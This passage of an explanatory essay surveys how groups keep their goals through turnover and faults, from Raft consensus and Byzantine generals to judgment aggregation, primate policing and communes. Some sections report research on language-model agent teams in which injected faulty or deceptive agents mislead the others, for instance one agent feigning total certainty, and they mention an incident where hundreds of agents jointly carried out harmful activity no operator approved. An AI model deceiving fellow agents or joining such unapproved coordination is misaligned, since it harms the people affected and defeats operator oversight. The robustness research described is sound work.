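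Turnover can also help a group learn. In 1991 the organisation theorist James March published a simulation of an organisation with a code, meaning its official rules and beliefs, and members with their own beliefs. All these beliefs are about the outside world. In each period the members adopt some of the code's beliefs, and the code is updated with beliefs from members who are right more often than it is. As the members come to agree with the code, they have fewer different beliefs to add to it. If the code and all the members agree on something false, the error becomes permanent.

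*Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning* (Jo, 2024) shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the code is wrong about one fact and only one member is right. In each period, the code changes to match this member's belief with probability q, and the member changes to match the code with probability p. If both happen in the same period, the code still ends up correct. The organisation therefore ends up with the right belief with probability q/(p + q − pq). When q is 0.5, this probability is 91% if the member conforms slowly (p = 0.1) and 53% if the member conforms quickly (p = 0.9).

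Replacing members can restore what such an organisation has lost. March gave each member a fixed chance per period of being replaced by someone with random beliefs. Moderate turnover improved the organisation's code when members conformed quickly, but turnover made it worse when they conformed slowly. The recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they were useful because they knew different things. March also let about one in fifty of the facts change each period. Without turnover, the code eventually became no more accurate than guessing. When a tenth of the members were replaced each period, it stayed moderately accurate.

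A later simulation, *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, adds more features of real organisations and also finds low turnover beneficial when members conform quickly. Calantone, Zhao and Miller (2006), in *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model*, let members learn directly from one another and gave them some knowledge that no code can record. They report that their results qualify March's conclusions.

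All these models are about knowledge, and the benefit may not carry over to goals. March's code learns only from members whose beliefs are more accurate than its own, which filters out most of recruits' false beliefs. Nothing similar filters their goals, because a recruit who wants the lifeboat station to become a yacht club isn't mistaken about any fact. An organisation that wants to learn without changing its purpose would have to recruit people with different beliefs but the same goals, and interviewers may find it hard to tell a difference in beliefs from a difference in goals.

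### Changing members without splitting the group

Even a well-paced change of members can split a group if some members still follow the old membership list while others follow the new one. Engineers have studied this problem in clusters, sets of computers that keep copies of the same data so that a service keeps running when one crashes. In Raft, a widely used method for keeping a cluster in agreement, the machines elect a leader, and a decision becomes final once a majority has recorded it. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one machine. That shared machine votes for at most one candidate per round, and never for one whose records are less up to date than its own.

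Suppose a cluster of three machines, A, B and C, grows to five by adding D and E. The new membership list can't reach every machine at the same instant. A and B still have the old list, so they elect A with two votes out of three. C, D and E have the new list and elect C with three votes out of five. These two majorities share no member, so the cluster now has two leaders. If it sells theatre tickets, A can sell the last seat to one customer while C sells it to another.

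Raft prevents this by putting a transitional stage, called joint consensus, between the two lists. The leader sends out a joint list, and any machine using it requires two votes from A, B and C and three votes from all five machines. A rival leader under the old list would also need two votes from A, B and C, so the two sets of voters must overlap. Once both majorities have recorded the joint list, no candidate with only the old list can win, and the leader sends out the new list. Decisions under the new list need three votes out of five, as decisions under the joint list did, so those sets of voters overlap too. At no point can the old and new memberships both make decisions independently. A merger that needs approval from both companies' shareholders works in much the same way.

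A simpler version of Raft left out the joint stage and changed one machine at a time. Each change is safe by itself, because the old and new majorities always overlap when a cluster adds or removes a single machine. But students who were trying to formalise the method found that two changes can produce majorities that don't overlap if the second begins before the first has finished or failed. For example, the leader of a cluster of machines 1, 2, 3 and 4 is machine 1, which begins to add machine 5 and then goes offline. Its successor, which has no record of the addition, removes machine 1 from the original four. Machines 1, 4 and 5 are a majority of the enlarged cluster, and machines 2 and 3 are a majority of the reduced one, so the two majorities have no machine in common. The fix requires a new leader to get one decision of its own recorded by a majority before it changes the membership,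 which ensures that no half-finished change can take effect later.

Clusters usually have plenty of time to finish one change before the next. In tests with five machines and suitable settings, a cluster replaced a crashed leader in about half a second at most, and a typical server runs for several months between failures. A human organisation that takes six months to replace a director has much less time to spare. Raft protects only the record of decisions. If the owners change the cluster's purpose, all five machines will record that instruction like any other.

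### Members who fail together

Overlapping majorities are useful only while enough members work. In lectures he gave in 1952 and published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from parts that often fail. In his main design, each signal travels on a bundle of many lines, most of which should agree. Between working steps, the machine repairs the bundle by taking the lines in random groups of three, and a small voting part passes each group's majority value to a line in the next bundle.

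Suppose that a fraction η of the lines is wrong. The majority of three random lines is wrong if two or three of them are, which has a probability of 3η² − 2η³. The voting part may also fail and pass on the opposite value, with a probability ε. The fraction of wrong lines after the repair is therefore about

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If 10% of the lines are wrong and each voting part fails 1% of the time, one repair reduces the wrong lines to 3.7%, a second to 1.4% and a third to about 1.1%. The share never falls below 1%, because the parts doing the repair are as unreliable as the rest, but errors no longer build up from step to step. If the voting parts fail more than a sixth of the time, the repairs add more errors than they remove, and the share of wrong lines drifts towards half, at which point the bundle carries no information. A group can benefit in the same way if it checks its work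 after every stage, while only a few members are mistaken, because by the end the mistaken members may be the majority.

The calculation assumes that the lines fail independently, which can greatly affect the result. Suppose a five-member committee decides by majority and each member fails 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, at least three members fail together about 0.9% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance that something makes all five fail at once, the committee's failure rate rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8%.

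| Members | Majority fails, independent failures only | Majority fails, with a 5% chance that all fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| 21 | 0.0001% | 5.0% |

Engineers call the failure of several parts from one shared cause a common-cause failure. Redundancy, meaning more members than the job needs, can make independent failures almost harmless, but adding members cannot bring this committee's failure rate below 5%. The shared cause also raises each member's own failure rate to 14.5%. But even if we make the members more reliable in other ways, so that each fails only 10% of the time overall, the committee of five fails 5.1% of the time, which is hardly better.

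The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had a dozen or so emergency generators in 2011, and one tsunami disabled nearly all of them. Members of a human group can also fail together, because they ate the same contaminated lunch, read the same misleading newspaper or took the same training course. Five members who share such a weakness may protect the group little more than one would.

### Members who mislead the others

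A member can fail by going silent, as a crashed machine does, but it can also give wrong information or tell different members contradictory things. Computer scientists call a member that does this Byzantine, after a puzzle in which the generals of a Byzantine army must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. The classical result is that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f Byzantine ones. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states this as a requirement that fewer than a third of the members be faulty.

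Three generals can't tolerate one traitor. Suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they heard. Loyal lieutenants must carry out the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave. The first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second tells him the order was "retreat". If the second lieutenant is lying, the commander is loyal and the first lieutenant must attack. But he would receive the same messages if the commander were the traitor and had given them different orders, so he must attack in that case too. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must obey the "retreat" he heard. So if the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats.

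A fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants compare the orders they received and follow the majority. If the commander is loyal, at least two of the three reports are correct. If he is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they compare the same three orders and reach the same decision, though it may be a bad one.

A group therefore needs more members to withstand deception than to withstand crashes. A group that decides by majority needs 2f + 1 members to survive f crashes, so five machines running Raft can lose two, but Raft doesn't protect them against even one that sends false messages. The bound for deception assumes that a lieutenant can misreport an order and nobody can prove it. If the commander signs his orders with a signature nobody can forge, three generals can tolerate one traitor. The proof of the bound doesn't depend on why a member sends false information,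 so it covers broken sensors as well as members with rival aims.

### Teams of AI agents with faulty members

Researchers have recently encountered these problems in teams of language-model agents, AI programs that divide up a task and talk to one another in ordinary sentences. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent in each team faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it would make errors that were hard to notice or by altering its messages before they reached the others. The other agents didn't know about the fault. The study covered six existing team designs and four tasks.

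| Structure | Example | Average loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | An analyst passes work to a coder, who passes it to a tester | 23.7% |
| Flat | Two agents exchange drafts and comments | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | Two agents debate and a judge decides | 5.5% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical teams' success to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the same work. This explanation seems right, and it implies that comparing versions matters more than rank. A chain of command in which each person sees only the previous person's work is a linear team, however many ranks it has. The size of the hierarchical teams' advantage is less certain, because each structure is represented by only two designs, and one of the linear designs and one of the flat ones only wrote code, the task that suffered most from errors. A faulty agent reduced performance by 22.6% in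 coding, 9.9% in mathematics, 5.4% in judging texts and 4.7% in translation.

The damage also depended on which agent was faulty. In two of the coding teams, the researchers corrupted the agent that gave instructions instead of the one that carried them out. Scores fell further, to 25.3 instead of 29.3 in one team and to 22.0 instead of 26.8 in the other. The agents carrying out the work had little reason to question their instructions. A judge who protects a team against faulty debaters could therefore do more damage than any of them if the judge were faulty.

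Two remedies helped considerably. One told every agent that it could challenge what the others sent it, and the other added an inspector that checked and corrected messages. One linear team scored 76.2 in coding with no faulty agent and 43.3 with one. Permission to challenge raised the lower score to 70.7, the inspector raised it to 74.4, and both together raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. The agents could apparently already recognise many of the errors, but pointing them out had not been part of their role.

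Injecting errors improved the results of some teams. An obvious mistake made another agent ask for a correction, and the faulty agent then repaired older mistakes in the same piece of work. Errors that nobody noticed were more harmful. A code comment that the bug was already fixed made agents in all six designs accept code that was still wrong. The study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. Better models should catch more mistakes, but they may also make mistakes that are harder to catch. When the researchers rewrote an agent's instructions, the average loss was 11.4% with GPT-3.5 and 18.2% with the stronger GPT-4o.

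Zheng and colleagues report that teams of language models can often exceed the Byzantine limit. They connected seven agents in six layouts and made as many as six of them faulty. With six faulty agents, in the layout where every agent could talk to every other, the agents' average accuracy on mathematics questions rose from 63% to 81% after discussion. The theorem still stands, because it has to hold for the worst possible traitors, and the faulty agents here were mostly just a weaker model. For the average to start at 63%, those six must have been right at least about 57% of the time, even if the good agent answered every question correctly. An agent can also check a mathematics answer for itself, whereas a lieutenant has no way to work out what his commander said. The test used only ten questions per task, and on questions about safety the results depended heavily on the layout. Average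 accuracy after discussion was 34% when a faulty agent sat at the centre of a star.

To improve on this, Zheng and colleagues gave more weight to more confident agents. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested the version that relies on agents' own statements of confidence against a deceptive agent. Each team had four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary that always claimed to be completely certain. On 30 common-sense questions, with all the agents connected, average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3% because the adversary persuaded nearly all the others.

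Lee and colleagues then had each agent score its neighbours' answers itself. Each agent discards up to three answers that it scores below its own, then revises its answer using the rest. In the same setting, average accuracy was 69.5% both before and after discussion. On 100 mathematics problems, it rose from 53.7% to 54.1%, while under the older method it fell from 52.7% to 42.3%. The new method thus protects a team from its worst member but does little to raise the team's average accuracy. It also depends on agents recognising bad answers, which they may fail to do if they would have made the same mistake themselves.

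A team can also fail without anyone believing anything false. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked agents to settle on one of the numbers they had proposed at the start. The agents had no reason to prefer one number over another, yet only 41.6% of 600 runs without a faulty agent ended in valid agreement. The rate fell from 46.6% for groups of four to 33.3% for groups of sixteen. The agents ran on two small models, and the larger reached valid agreement in 67.4% of runs, against 15.8% for the smaller, so a frontier model might reach agreement easily.

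Adding faulty agents made agreement rarer but hardly ever led the group to an invalid result. Usually the honest agents kept talking until time ran out. These groups failed because they stopped acting as one agent rather than because they adopted the wrong goal. Just mentioning the possibility of faulty agents also made agreement rarer. When the larger model's instructions did so, although no agents were faulty, valid agreement fell from 75.4% to 59.1%. But permission to challenge colleagues rescued the coding teams, so suspicion can evidently help or harm, depending on whether the agents can check who is right.

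### Why copies are poor backups

The easiest way to add members to an AI team is to run more copies of the same model. Another copy can immediately replace one that crashes, but the copies will tend to misinterpret the same questions, so five may give little more protection against that kind of error than one.

Using different models gives a group only limited protection from errors, because the models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compares fifteen models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all fifteen was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If fifteen models were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time.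 At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote can't identify which one.

Buying models from several companies doesn't guarantee independence either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a review of the use of AI to write and test software, explains that companies train on overlapping public data, sometimes start from the same base model and test against the same benchmarks. In one study it cites, combining models made them less likely to fail together, but reliability improved less than half as much as independence would predict. Another found that more capable models make more strongly correlated errors, so a team of the best available models may be the least diverse.

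Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to predict which models fail together than checking which company made them. They collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the replies in pairs, as a zip program would. Two texts that follow similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. They then shuffled the characters in the replies and repeated the comparison, which let them account for similarities that came only from the replies' length and the characters in them.

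They then gave the models questions from ten unrelated families of tests. Pairs whose replies followed less similar patterns were less likely to choose the same wrong answer. The association was modest, averaging −0.22 on a scale from −1 to 1, but it held in all ten families. Differences in what the replies meant did not predict shared errors once the patterns were taken into account. When Tieman and Markou picked groups of five models for their variety of patterns, a majority vote gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than in equally capable groups. This improvement is useful and requires only some file compression, but most of the shared errors remained.

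Tieman and Markou borrow a distinction from ecology to explain which differences between members matter. Members with different skills let a group do more things, but to protect any one job, a group needs several members who can all do it and who respond differently when something goes wrong. Three grasses that feed the same cattle protect against drought only if one of them survives it. Similarly, a lawyer, an accountant and an engineer who all trust the same false report give a company no protection against it.

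Shared flaws can affect what agents are willing to do as well as what they know. Tieman and Markou mention the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of agents worked together on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. If near-identical agents find the same bad reason persuasive, any more that are added to the group will join in the harm instead of objecting to it.

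People who want a team of AI agents to keep its goal face a tradeoff between using copies of one model and mixing different models. If the agents are identical copies, ordinary turnover is almost harmless, because a replacement has the same dispositions as the agent before it. A team of different models is somewhat less likely to abandon the goal all at once, but each replacement may interpret the same instructions a little differently.

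## Members who disagree, defect or no longer care

When members interpret the same instructions differently, their group can contradict itself even if each of them reasons well. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates this with an example from legal scholarship. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

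| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but majorities hold that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant isn't liable. This can happen because a different pair of judges supports each premise, and only Judge 3 supports both. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

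The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the conclusion, in which case the defendant goes free by two votes to one. It can also vote only on the premises and accept what follows from them, which makes the defendant liable. List and Pettit call this second method the premise-driven approach.

A cleverer way of counting votes can't remove the difficulty. List and Pettit proved that no rule for combining judgments can meet all three of these conditions and still always give the group a complete and consistent set of views that includes whatever follows from it:

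- Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of members' views, provided that each member's own views are complete, consistent and include whatever follows from them.
- Anonymity: the result doesn't depend on which members hold which views.
- Systematicity: the group's view on each proposition depends only on what members think of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

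The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge two independent propositions, P and Q, as well as "P and Q" and its negation. If three members hold the judges' views, with P for the contract and Q for the breach, two accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both P and Q". Under anonymity and systematicity, propositions with equally many supporters get the same treatment, so the group has to accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", because it has rejected the negation. But "P and Q" implies P, which the group has also rejected. Similar splits prove the theorem for groups of any other size.

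Working groups therefore give up one of the conditions or leave some questions undecided. A company often gives its directors the last word, which abandons anonymity. A group can also require a large majority. If it has k questions to settle and adopts only views that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support, it never contradicts itself. The court has three questions, so a bench of nine would need seven votes for each finding, and it would often reach no decision.

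A group with an odd number of members can decide every question by majority without contradicting itself if its members can be lined up from left to right so that, on every question, the supporters are all at one end. This works because the majority always agrees with the person in the middle. It lasts only as long as the members fit the line, and one newcomer with an unusual combination of views can make the group's majority decisions contradict each other again.

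### How one newcomer can change the verdict

The premise-driven approach gives up systematicity because it treats premises and conclusions differently. It also changes how turnover can affect the group. Suppose Judge 1 retires and the other two judges keep their views.

| What Judge 1's successor finds | Verdict by voting on the premises | Verdict by voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A contract but no breach, like Judge 1 | Liable | Not liable |
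| Neither a contract nor a breach | Not liable | Not liable |
| Both a contract and a breach | Liable | Liable |

If Judge 1's successor finds neither a contract nor a breach, the two judges agree that the defendant should go free. But if the court votes on the premises, the replacement reverses its verdict, because a majority no longer finds a valid contract. A successor who finds both a contract and a breach disagrees with Judge 1 about the outcome but does not change the premise-based verdict.

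Whether voting on premises or on conclusions is more robust depends on how newcomers differ from the people they replace. A group that votes on conclusions keeps its position if newcomers want the same outcome as their predecessors, whatever their reasons. A group that votes on premises can keep its position even when a newcomer wants a different outcome, but it may lose that position when someone supports the same outcome for new reasons. Voting on premises makes more sense for a group, such as a court, whose purpose is to apply certain principles. A campaign to close a coal mine might do better to vote on the conclusion, since it can succeed whether its members worry about the climate or the noise.

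The premise-driven approach can even commit a group to something that all its members oppose. In an example from List and Pettit, three workers who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should make this sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. Each worker doubts a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each premise, so a vote on the premises commits the company to buying the device. If one worker then leaves and the successor doubts two of the premises, the company drops the plan.

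The same problem can arise gradually. List and Pettit describe a party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If the earlier votes stand, the party may have to make the cuts even though most members oppose them. If it had voted on the cuts first, it might have rejected them and given up the tax cut or the defence spending instead. A member who joins in August therefore inherits a policy that depends partly on the order in which the party voted on the issues.

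### Alice, Bob and the cake

The three workers might refuse to pay for the device. A group needs its members to carry out decisions that go against them, and Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, thinks that standard theory handles this badly. In that theory, an ideal agent maximises expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that if several such agents merge into one, the new agent's utility function must be a weighted average of theirs, under assumptions that seem reasonable.

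Ngo asks what happens when Alice and Bob merge. Each of them cares only about having cake, and each extra cake is worth as much as the last. Suppose there are N cakes and Alice gets a of them. If the merged agent gives her utility the weight w and Bob's the weight 1 − w, its own utility is

wa + (1 − w)(N − a) = (1 − w)N + (2w − 1)a

This is greatest if Alice gets every cake when w is more than a half, and if Bob gets every cake when w is less than a half. When w is exactly a half, the merged agent doesn't care who gets them, and even a tiny incentive could lead it to give them all to one person.

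Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the cakes, but a merged agent of this kind can't prefer the toss to both possible outcomes, because the toss's expected utility lies between the utilities of the two outcomes. The greater danger is that whoever loses the toss gets nothing from the agreement and has a strong reason to renege. The merger is therefore fragile when one member stops benefiting, which is a predictable disturbance.

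Several readers objected. One pointed out that if Alice values every cake equally, she should welcome a fair gamble that gives her slightly more on average. Suppose that on half of all days the same money buys either twelve cakes for Alice or eight for Bob, and on the other days the numbers are reversed. If they split the money every day, each gets an average of five cakes a day. If they always buy for the person whose cakes are cheaper that day, each averages six. The all-or-nothing result also depends on assuming that each extra cake is worth as much as the last. If Alice's and Bob's utilities were the logarithms of their shares, for instance, the merged agent would give Alice the fraction w of the cakes. Ngo accepted these points, but replied that such bargains soon fail when the bargaining is less than ideal.

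Another reader argued that rational agents have to end up as a single maximiser. Two agents would reject any merger if another were better for both, so they would choose an efficient one, where neither could be made better off without making the other worse off. Every such merger maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. Sometimes the agents would need a coin toss to decide which maximiser to become, but the reader expected that agents with realistic, complicated preferences usually wouldn't.

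Ngo's answer is that most people would rather accept some inefficiency than trust someone else with all the power. If each partner in a married couple makes some of the decisions, they will sometimes act at cross purposes. It would be more efficient for one partner to decide everything while giving due weight to the other's wishes. But nothing would make that partner keep considering the other's wishes after gaining all the power. Ngo thinks that countries accept the inefficiencies of democracy for the same reason.

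The other side replied that two AI systems could jointly build a successor, each checking that the successor had the agreed goals, and then hand over everything they owned and shut down. Ngo thinks this could work if the goals were written out in the successor's code, but not if they were hidden in a neural network that nobody could interpret. He came to think that legible goals matter most for merging. Companies can merge fairly easily because maximising shareholder value is a relatively simple aim, and royal marriages could unite kingdoms because they reduced the interests of a whole country to those of one family.

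Ngo proposes coalitional agency as an alternative to a single maximiser. The members agree on a way of making decisions that each has an interest in following. For example, two people can share a cake by having one cut it and the other choose a piece. In a larger group, each member might control one kind of decision, or the members might vote.

This makes defection less tempting, but it brings back the judges' problem, because a group that divides its decisions or votes on them can contradict itself. Ngo acknowledges that such a procedure may not have beliefs or goals of its own. He hopes that ideal bargaining would often lead members to a procedure that does, but this is a conjecture. He favours drawing a ballot at random as one method for settling disagreements about values, which resembles the random-dictator rule that made countries hard to predict in the voting simulation.

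In an earlier essay, *Coalitional agency*, Ngo also considers why later members would keep a bargain that no outsider can enforce. He suggests that a person who breaks promises made by a past self has less reason to expect a future self to keep the promises made today. Similarly, a board that honours its predecessors' pledges helps to sustain a practice that will protect its own pledges later. A board that doesn't care what happens after it leaves has no such reason to honour them, and Ngo calls the idea speculative. He also warns that an organisation in which everyone has a say in every decision tends to decay, and suggests clear limits on what each member may decide.

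### Working for a goal you don't share

Alice and Bob both want something from the merger, but many employees want only their wages and may not care about their employer's goal. Michael Bratman's account of acting together, the best known in philosophy, has trouble with such people. He argues in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* that the abilities people use to plan their own lives are, with a few additions, enough to explain how small groups act together.

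Suppose a couple are cooking dinner. On Bratman's account, each intends that the two of them cook it, and that they do so through both their intentions, which rules out one grabbing the other's hands and using them to chop vegetables. Their detailed plans also have to fit together. If one plans to add water to the pan and the other secretly swaps the water for wine, they aren't fully cooperating. All of this has to be common knowledge between them, and each adjusts to what the other is doing while they cook.

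Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, argues that this requires too much commitment. In his example, Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to follow his instructions, then tells Baker to scrape the old paint off Abel's house and Charlie to apply the new paint. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting, and Baker says he doesn't mind because he will get his money anyway. If Baker had intended that the two of them paint the house, he would have tried to change Charlie's mind, told Abel or done the painting himself. Yet if Charlie changes his mind and finishes, the two will have intentionally painted the house together.

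Large groups pose another difficulty for Bratman's account. To intend something is to settle that it will happen, and it seems odd that one person could settle what two people will do. Bratman answers that each person can predict that the other's intention depends on his or her own. This works for a couple cooking dinner, but a programmer at Microsoft has never heard of most of the other employees, whose intentions don't depend on the programmer's.

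Shapiro therefore replaces shared intentions with a shared plan. A large group shares a plan if somebody designed the plan so that the members could act together by following it, and most of them accept it. To accept the plan, members have to be willing to do their own parts and let others do theirs, but they needn't want it to succeed or know everything in it. The group acts together if the members do their parts, settle conflicts openly and peacefully, and get the job done as a result, and if all this is common knowledge.

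In *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, Ludwig says Bratman aims to give sufficient conditions for activities such as singing duets and having conversations. Bratman can therefore agree that Baker and Charlie act together in some other way, which narrows the dispute. But the two accounts still describe groups that respond very differently to losing a member.

If one of two cooks who meet Bratman's conditions has to leave, the other has a reason to find a substitute or finish the dinner alone, so the commitment that unites the group also helps to repair it. A substitute has to form new intentions that mesh with those of the remaining cook, though. If Charlie, one of Abel's house painters, leaves, a replacement only needs to accept Abel's plan. But Baker, the other painter, won't look for one, so the painting depends on Abel noticing that Charlie has gone. Shapiro accepts that groups of indifferent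 people need detailed instructions and may also need supervision. When these measures work well, an indifferent member does much the same as a committed one.

Giving one member authority is an easy way to coordinate a group. Shapiro describes friends sailing from New York to Nova Scotia. On an earlier voyage they had trouble coordinating in storms and wasted time debating whether to stop in Maine. This time they appoint a captain, whose orders make everyone's plans fit together without further discussion. But if the crew have agreed to obey only this particular captain, they will have to choose another when she leaves, possibly in the middle of a storm. They can avoid this by agreeing in advance that the most experienced sailor on board is always captain.

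The captaincy is then an office that remains when its holder leaves. The crew can also agree to keep following a former captain's orders until a new captain cancels them. American presidents similarly inherit their predecessors' orders and have to repeal the ones they don't want. Under other rules, nobody needs to know what an official privately intends. For example, a loan is approved when the bank manager stamps the form, even if the manager was thinking about something else.

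Indifferent members are unlikely to push a group towards goals of their own, but they are also unlikely to object when somebody changes the plan. Baker and Charlie would paint the house any colour that Abel or his successor chose, just as Flint's house-builders would follow a new page in their blueprint. *What kinds of group are group agents?* (Lewis-Martin 2022) goes further than Shapiro and argues that employees' attitudes generally don't matter to a large corporation's goals. It cites strikes as evidence, since most of a company's workers could never go on strike if they shared the company's aims. But strikes also show that workers' attitudes start to matter once they no longer accept the plan, as happened when the unpaid soldiers left the river crossing to loot the nearest town.

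### Monkeys that break up fights

Groups can also restrain members who put their own interests first. Such defectors exist at every scale, including cancer cells, which multiply at the body's expense. Flack, Krakauer and de Waal (2005), in *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies*, tested the effect of such restraint among 84 pigtailed macaques living in a large outdoor compound in Georgia. In this species, a few powerful animals break up other monkeys' fights, which biologists call policing. They often do this without taking sides, and sometimes just by walking over. Three of the four adult males and the highest-ranking female had intervened effectively 34.5 times each on average, while the other 44 adults and near-adults averaged 5.8.

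The researchers shut those three males indoors for ten hours on randomly chosen days, about once a fortnight for twenty weeks. The rest of the group could still see and hear them. The researchers watched the group for 78 hours on these days and for 156 hours on ordinary days. With the males away, the other monkeys were more aggressive, had fewer friendly interactions and reconciled less often after fights, and none of them took over the policing.

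Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006), in *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, used the same removals to study who groomed, played and sat with whom. The loss of three possible partners could by itself have explained any change, so the researchers deleted the three males from the records of ordinary days before comparing them with the days of removal. The remaining monkeys still had significantly fewer grooming and play partners when the males were away. They also kept more to partners who were about as well connected as they were. The number of companions they sat in contact with did not change significantly.

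For comparison, the researchers examined the removal of a sick, low-ranking female by vets and found no similar harm. This shows that losing any one monkey doesn't always have the same effect, but removing one weak female is a poor comparison for removing three powerful males. The males may have calmed the group in ways other than breaking up fights. A struggle for their places seems a less likely explanation, since low-ranking monkeys attacked their superiors less than usual while the males were away.

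According to *Detecting Instability in Animal Social Networks*, policing depends on a very unequal distribution of power, so it may stabilise only societies that share this feature. Beisner and McCowan (2013), in *Policing in Nonhuman Primates*, studied seven large captive groups of rhesus macaques and proposed that monkeys can also keep the peace without being impartial, for example by supporting a low-ranking animal that isn't a relative.

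These experiments are about preserving a group rather than a goal. The macaques had no shared goal that an observer could have checked before and after the removals, which instead made their life together worse. Ten hours is also too short to show whether other monkeys would eventually have started policing. Among people, someone who settles quarrels can help a group stay together whatever its purpose, whether it is a monastery or a gang.

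### What communes demand of their members

A group can also make itself unattractive to people who don't mean to contribute. Suppose belonging to a commune is worth 10 to a believer, who values the shared life, and 6 to a freeloader, who values only the meals. If the commune requires everyone to accept hardships that lower this value by 8, the believer still gains by staying, but the freeloader does better to leave. Anthropologists call this costly signalling, because members who accept the hardships show the others that they are committed.

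*Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) compared how long 83 nineteenth-century American communes lasted with how many rituals and restrictions each one imposed, such as bans on alcohol or limits on contact with outsiders. Religious communes that demanded more of their members tended to last longer, but secular communes that demanded more did not. Hardship alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough to hold a group together. One possible explanation is that a sacrifice means more to members who think it sacred, whereas people who gave up coffee to be more efficient may later decide that giving it up doesn't help.

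Historical records can't show that the demands caused the communes to last. A commune whose members are already devoted can demand more without losing them, and may last because of their devotion. Sosis had also reported that a secular commune's yearly risk of breaking up was as much as four times that of a religious one, but Bader, Mencken and Parker (2019), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, point out that earlier conclusions about religion typically came from comparisons that left out other differences between communes. When they accounted for several of these differences in a study of 454 modern American communes, religion had no significant direct effect on survival, but population, age and land ownership did. Their study covers a different century and doesn't test costly demands, so it casts more doubt on religion's general advantage than on Sosis and Bressler's finding about sacrifice.

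A commune's survival is better evidence that it has kept its goals than survival is for most groups, because living together and sharing property was usually part of what members wanted. The evidence is still incomplete, since a commune that set out to reform the world might settle for running a good farm and still be counted as a success for lasting. An organisation can also survive after giving up the goal of a shared life. The Oneida Community in New York abandoned communal living in 1881 and became a joint-stock company, which made silverware for more than a century.

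### Stubborn minorities

Committed members can also overturn what a group has settled on. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language-model agents play a naming game. In each turn, the program paired two agents at random, and each chose a name from a list of letters. Each agent gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see the results of their last few games, usually five, but didn't know they belonged to a larger population. In groups of 24 choosing from ten letters, a single name took over within about fifteen rounds for three of the four models, and more slowly for the fourth.

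The researchers then started new populations in which every agent remembered only one name, and added agents that always used a different one. The added agents had little success when there were fewer than a certain number of them, but with more than that, all the other agents adopted their name.

A simple model shows why there can be such a tipping point. Suppose that ordinary agents use the new name whenever at least three of their last five partners did. If 10% of the population is committed to the new name, about 1 in 100 of the others use it too, and the total share using it settles at about 11%. But each agent that switches makes others more likely to switch. If 20% are committed, the share keeps rising until nearly everyone has switched. The tipping point in this model is about 16.5%.

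The tipping points varied widely. One committed agent was enough in a population of 48 (2%), but with another model and another name, it took 16 out of 24 (67%). Populations of a third model abandoned one name without any committed agents. In an earlier experiment on people, which Ashery and colleagues cite, the threshold was about 25%. The Byzantine limit of one third does not apply here, because the committed agents send no false messages and the others change to match their partners.

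A developer who tested each agent alone, before it had played any games, would have found no sign of the difference between names. With no memory of earlier games, agents running on the model Llama 3.1 chose the letters Q and M about equally often. A preference appeared only after they had played. An agent that had chosen M and then Q, failing to match its partner each time, chose M next in 85% of cases. An agent that had chosen Q and then M, also without a match, chose Q next in only 45%. Small asymmetries like this add up as agents keep meeting, until the whole population favours M and is much harder to move away from it.

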